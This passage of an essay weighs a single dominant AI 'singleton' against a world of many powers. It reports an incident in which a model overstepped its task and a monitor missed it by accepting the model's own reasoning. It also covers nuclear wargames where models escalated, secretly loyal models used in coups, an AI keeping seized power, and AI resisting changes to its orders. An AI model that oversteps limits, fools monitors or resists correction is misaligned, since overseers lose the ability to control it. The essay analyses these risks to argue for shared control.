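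PyPI removed the malicious software within an hour, and Anthropic could change the tests and retrain its models. Nobody could take these steps against a singleton that resisted. AI monitors might not be enough either. One monitor that Anthropic tested afterwards missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's written reasoning that nothing real was at stake.

### Simulated nuclear crises

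In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested how language models behave when they command nuclear weapons. Three models played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides announced their intentions and then secretly chose their actual moves. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. A random accident occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one.

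| Model | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons or went further | Games in which it threatened a strategic nuclear strike or went further | Games in which its action became full nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Only Gemini deliberately chose full nuclear war, and it did so in one game. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because of the accident rule, although it had already chosen extreme actions. No model made even a minimal concession. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in every game with a deadline, but in only 17 per cent of its games without one.

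These percentages are a poor guide to what an AI would do in a real crisis. The sample is small, newer models have replaced all three players, and a model may treat an imaginary city differently from a real one. A model's choices can also depend heavily on how the scenario is framed, as Max Lamparth and colleagues found in a 2024 study that Payne cites. They compared language models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China, and the models were more aggressive than the experts.

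*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) describes a game closer to the position of a would-be singleton. Two fictional countries compete for a resource called "oranium", and only one of them has nuclear weapons. Launching them destroys the other country and wins the game. Nine models played, and some recommended a strike more often in one language than in another. This is another reason to distrust any single percentage, and it is also worrying because the decision to destroy a country should not depend on the language of the question.

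*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) warns that evidence for one step towards a catastrophe does not automatically support the whole path. Anthropic's incidents show that a capable AI can cause real harm while pursuing a task and explain away evidence that it should stop. They do not show that a superintelligence would want to rule. A superintelligence might understand people's wishes much better than today's models do, or it might be much better at recognising a test and behaving well until it ended. Anthropic's normal testing did not reveal how serious the problem was, even in a model far short of superintelligence. The evidence is therefore a good reason not to give an AI final authority, but it cannot show how likely a superintelligence is to go wrong.

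One possible safeguard is to limit the AI's mandate, for example to preventing attacks in space. But Mythos 5 already had a narrow task, although nobody had told it which systems were off limits. Clear limits would help more if people could enforce them, but then those people would be above the AI and it would not be a singleton. A singleton's limits therefore last only as long as it respects them.

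### Soldiers who cannot refuse

In August 1991 a group of Soviet officials tried to remove Mikhail Gorbachev from power. They wanted a special forces unit to storm the Russian parliament, but the unit's officers refused, and the coup collapsed within three days. Dictators have always needed soldiers to fight for them and officials to run the country, and any of them might refuse.

In *AI-enabled coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could remove this protection. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with machines that obeyed him rather than the law. A company executive could secretly train a model to be loyal to him, and that model might pass its loyalty on to later models it helped build. A small group with sole access to the best AI could use it to plan a coup, as if thousands of brilliant strategists and hackers were working for the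 group.

Suppose a coup needs ten army units, and each has an 80 per cent chance of obeying. If the units decide independently, the chance that all ten obey is only 11 per cent. If ten copies of one AI control the units and always make the same choice, the chance is 80 per cent. This uniformity could also protect a country, since an AI that reliably refused illegal orders would refuse them everywhere at once. Much would then depend on who trained the AI and whether anyone else could check their work.

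A coup in one country would create a singleton only if that country could already dominate the others. But Amadori and colleagues point out that a state might win the AI race and still be unable to stay stable at home. A democracy that gained a decisive strategic advantage could therefore end up giving control of the world to whichever faction captured its AI. This seriously weakens the argument that a democracy should win the race because it would use its power well.

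A coup could also make an AI takeover more likely. A comment on *AI-enabled coups* argues that the plotters would have to trust the AI to seize power for them and could not easily use other people to control it. If the AI had goals of its own, it could keep the power for itself.

The natural defence is to divide control. Davidson and colleagues want developers to train AIs to refuse to help with coups, test them for hidden loyalties, and give several institutions access to the most powerful systems. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends spreading data centres and the most important parts of the chip industry among democratic countries. Control of a singleton could be divided too, for example by requiring a parliament, a court and several national governments to consent to any change to its orders.

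Shared control can work even when time is short. In October 1962 the captain of a Soviet submarine wrongly concluded that war had begun and considered firing a nuclear torpedo, but another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, persuaded him not to. An AI that ran missile defences could not consult several people about every interception, but changes to its rules could require their consent. This arrangement would fail if the people who shared control conspired, or if all their information came from the AI.

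### An order that nobody can withdraw

A singleton could also do terrible harm without a misaligned AI or a would-be dictator. Suppose a democratic world government orders an AI to stop anyone from developing a technology that could kill a million people. Terrorists might try to change the order, so the government tells the AI to resist anyone who tries. Forty years later, a new disease appears, and a vaccine can only be made with a forbidden technique. The AI follows its original order and blocks the vaccine, and by design nobody can change that order.

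People make more of these mistakes when they are in a hurry. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes a twentieth century that happens ten times as fast. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer an ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the discussions, later said that a decision made within 24 hours would have been quite different and much riskier. A government with only a few weeks to write a superintelligence's permanent instructions might well leave out something vital.

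In "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan examined how bad governments end. A totalitarian government tries to control almost every part of life and to remake human nature. Nazi Germany fell because it lost a war, and Caplan thinks Hitler might otherwise have ruled until he died. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, even though their policies starved millions. In both the Soviet Union and China, the worst of the terror ended because a new leader did not want to continue it.

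Caplan argues that those new leaders changed course partly because they saw that people in freer countries were richer and happier. A regime could cut off outside contact to keep its officials from learning this, but it would then fall behind its rivals. A totalitarian world government would not have this problem, because it would have no rivals and no freer country for its officials to admire.

Technology could help such a government mainly by solving the problem of succession. Caplan thinks the main threat was a secret sceptic who rose to the top of the party, not dissidents, so better surveillance of ordinary people would make little difference. Brain scans or genetic tests might identify such sceptics, and drugs that slowed ageing might keep the original dictator alive. Caplan does not discuss rule by an AI, which would never need a successor if it could preserve its goals.

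He also offers rough probabilities that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next thousand years and then last for at least a thousand more:

| Assumption | Caplan's probability |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| The number of countries does not fall | 0.1% |
| Only one country remains | 25% |

These figures imply that Caplan saw at most about a 20 per cent chance that only one country would remain. Someone who accepted his 25 per cent but gave a world state a 60 per cent chance of forming would put the chance of lasting totalitarianism at 15 per cent or more. Caplan calls the numbers guesswork, and they are useful mainly because they make his reasoning explicit. In a post for Econlib (2008), he warned that people who turn to world government to prevent catastrophes could bring about lasting totalitarianism, which he considered a greater catastrophe.

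Bostrom suggested to Caplan that a democratic world government might protect people from a totalitarian one better than the present system does. Caplan replied that a world government would probably begin as a democracy, but if it later became totalitarian, nobody would be left outside it to help. He also doubted that anyone could keep an AI breakthrough to themselves long enough to conquer the world. So far, the small leads of today's AI companies support that doubt.

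Caplan recognises that tyranny can last even when there are several independent powers. In George Orwell's *1984*, three totalitarian states fight one another forever, and none sets a better example for the others. Comparison with other powers helps prevent lasting tyranny only if at least one power is fairly free.

A mistaken order would be less dangerous if it expired automatically. The United States banned alcohol by constitutional amendment in 1919 and could repeal the ban in 1933 because the ban had left the amendment procedure intact. An AI's mandate could also be reversible if it lapsed every ten years unless elected representatives renewed it. The AI would have to let them decide without deceiving or pressuring them, and stop if they voted against renewal. It would also have to put this rule above its task, and nobody yet knows how to guarantee that.

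### Many AIs could be worse

Competition is also dangerous. The players in Payne's games were rivals, so the results are at least as much a warning about many AIs as about one. Rendall and colleagues add that a race would encourage governments to automate decisions about nuclear weapons. AI power is also hard to measure, so both sides in a crisis might expect to win.

Having more developers also creates more chances to lose control. Roussel and colleagues assume a 15 per cent chance of losing control, based on their own reading of surveys in which between 38 and 51 per cent of AI researchers gave a disaster on this scale at least a 10 per cent chance. If five developers each ran that risk independently, the chance that at least one would lose control would be 56 per cent. The others might be able to contain the escaped AI, which nobody could do if it were already a singleton, but they could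 do little if it had released a deadly virus before they noticed.

Thompson (2025), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, reaches a more hopeful conclusion about competition. He assumes that superintelligent AIs are misaligned and greedy, and asks when they would refrain from taking everything. If people can move from one AI's territory to another's, each AI has a reason to treat them well. A single AI that rules everyone still has a reason to keep them productive, because it can take a share of what they produce, as a king collects more tax from a prosperous country. Thompson concludes that people are worse off under one AI than under several, but survive under either.

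The argument works only if people produce something that the AI wants and could not get more cheaply without them. If robots could do all the same work for less, people would lose their bargaining power and the protection it gives them, whether the AI had competitors or a monopoly.

### When would a singleton be worth the risk?

Four probabilities are enough for a simple comparison:

- B is the chance that a singleton turns out badly.
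- S is the chance of recovering from a bad singleton.
- C is the chance of a catastrophe in a world of many powers.
- M is the chance of recovering from that catastrophe.

Suppose a good future is worth 1, a permanent disaster is worth 0, and recovery restores the full value. The expected loss is then B × (1 − S) with a singleton and C × (1 − M) with many powers. The figures in the table are illustrations, not estimates.

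| B | S | C | M | Loss with a singleton | Loss with many powers | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5% | 30% | 60% | 19% | 12% | Many powers |
| 10% | 5% | 30% | 60% | 9.5% | 12% | Singleton |
| 20% | 50% | 30% | 60% | 10% | 12% | Singleton |
| 20% | 5% | 30% | 10% | 19% | 27% | Singleton |
| 20% | 5% | 10% | 60% | 19% | 4% | Many powers |

In the top row, a catastrophe among many powers is more likely than a bad singleton, but many powers are still the better choice because the world is much more likely to recover from such a catastrophe. With the other three figures unchanged, a singleton would be better only if its chance of turning out badly were below about 13 per cent.

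The chance of recovering from a bad singleton is probably low, because by definition it can defeat every challenge to its rule. Recovery would depend on the singleton reforming itself. In a world of many powers, recovery depends on the kind of disaster. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish human extinction from a permanent collapse of civilisation and a permanent loss of human influence over the future. Extinction allows no recovery, but the survivors of even a large nuclear war might rebuild. The case for a singleton is therefore much stronger when the main alternative is extinction than when the main alternative is a terrible but limited war.

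Caplan's 25 per cent estimate already accounts for the chance of recovery, because he counts only governments that last a thousand years. Anyone who accepts it should prefer many powers to a singleton, unless those powers have more than a 25 per cent chance of causing a permanent disaster. The threshold should be higher for a singleton run by an AI, because the AI could also be misaligned.

The comparison leaves out the danger of creating the singleton. If the attempt had a 10 per cent chance of causing a permanent disaster, the loss in the second row would rise from 9.5 to 18.6 per cent, and many powers would become the better choice. The comparison also treats all permanent disasters as equally bad, but Caplan suggests that endless totalitarianism might be worse than extinction. If it were worth −1 rather than 0, and every bad singleton led to it, the loss in the fourth row would double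 to 38 per cent, which would again favour many powers.

Independent powers have a reason to delay creating a singleton. They can still create one later if they learn how to make it safe, but a bad singleton may never let them reverse the decision. Waiting is also risky. If a world of many powers ran a 0.5 per cent risk of permanent disaster every year, the total risk would reach 39 per cent after a century.
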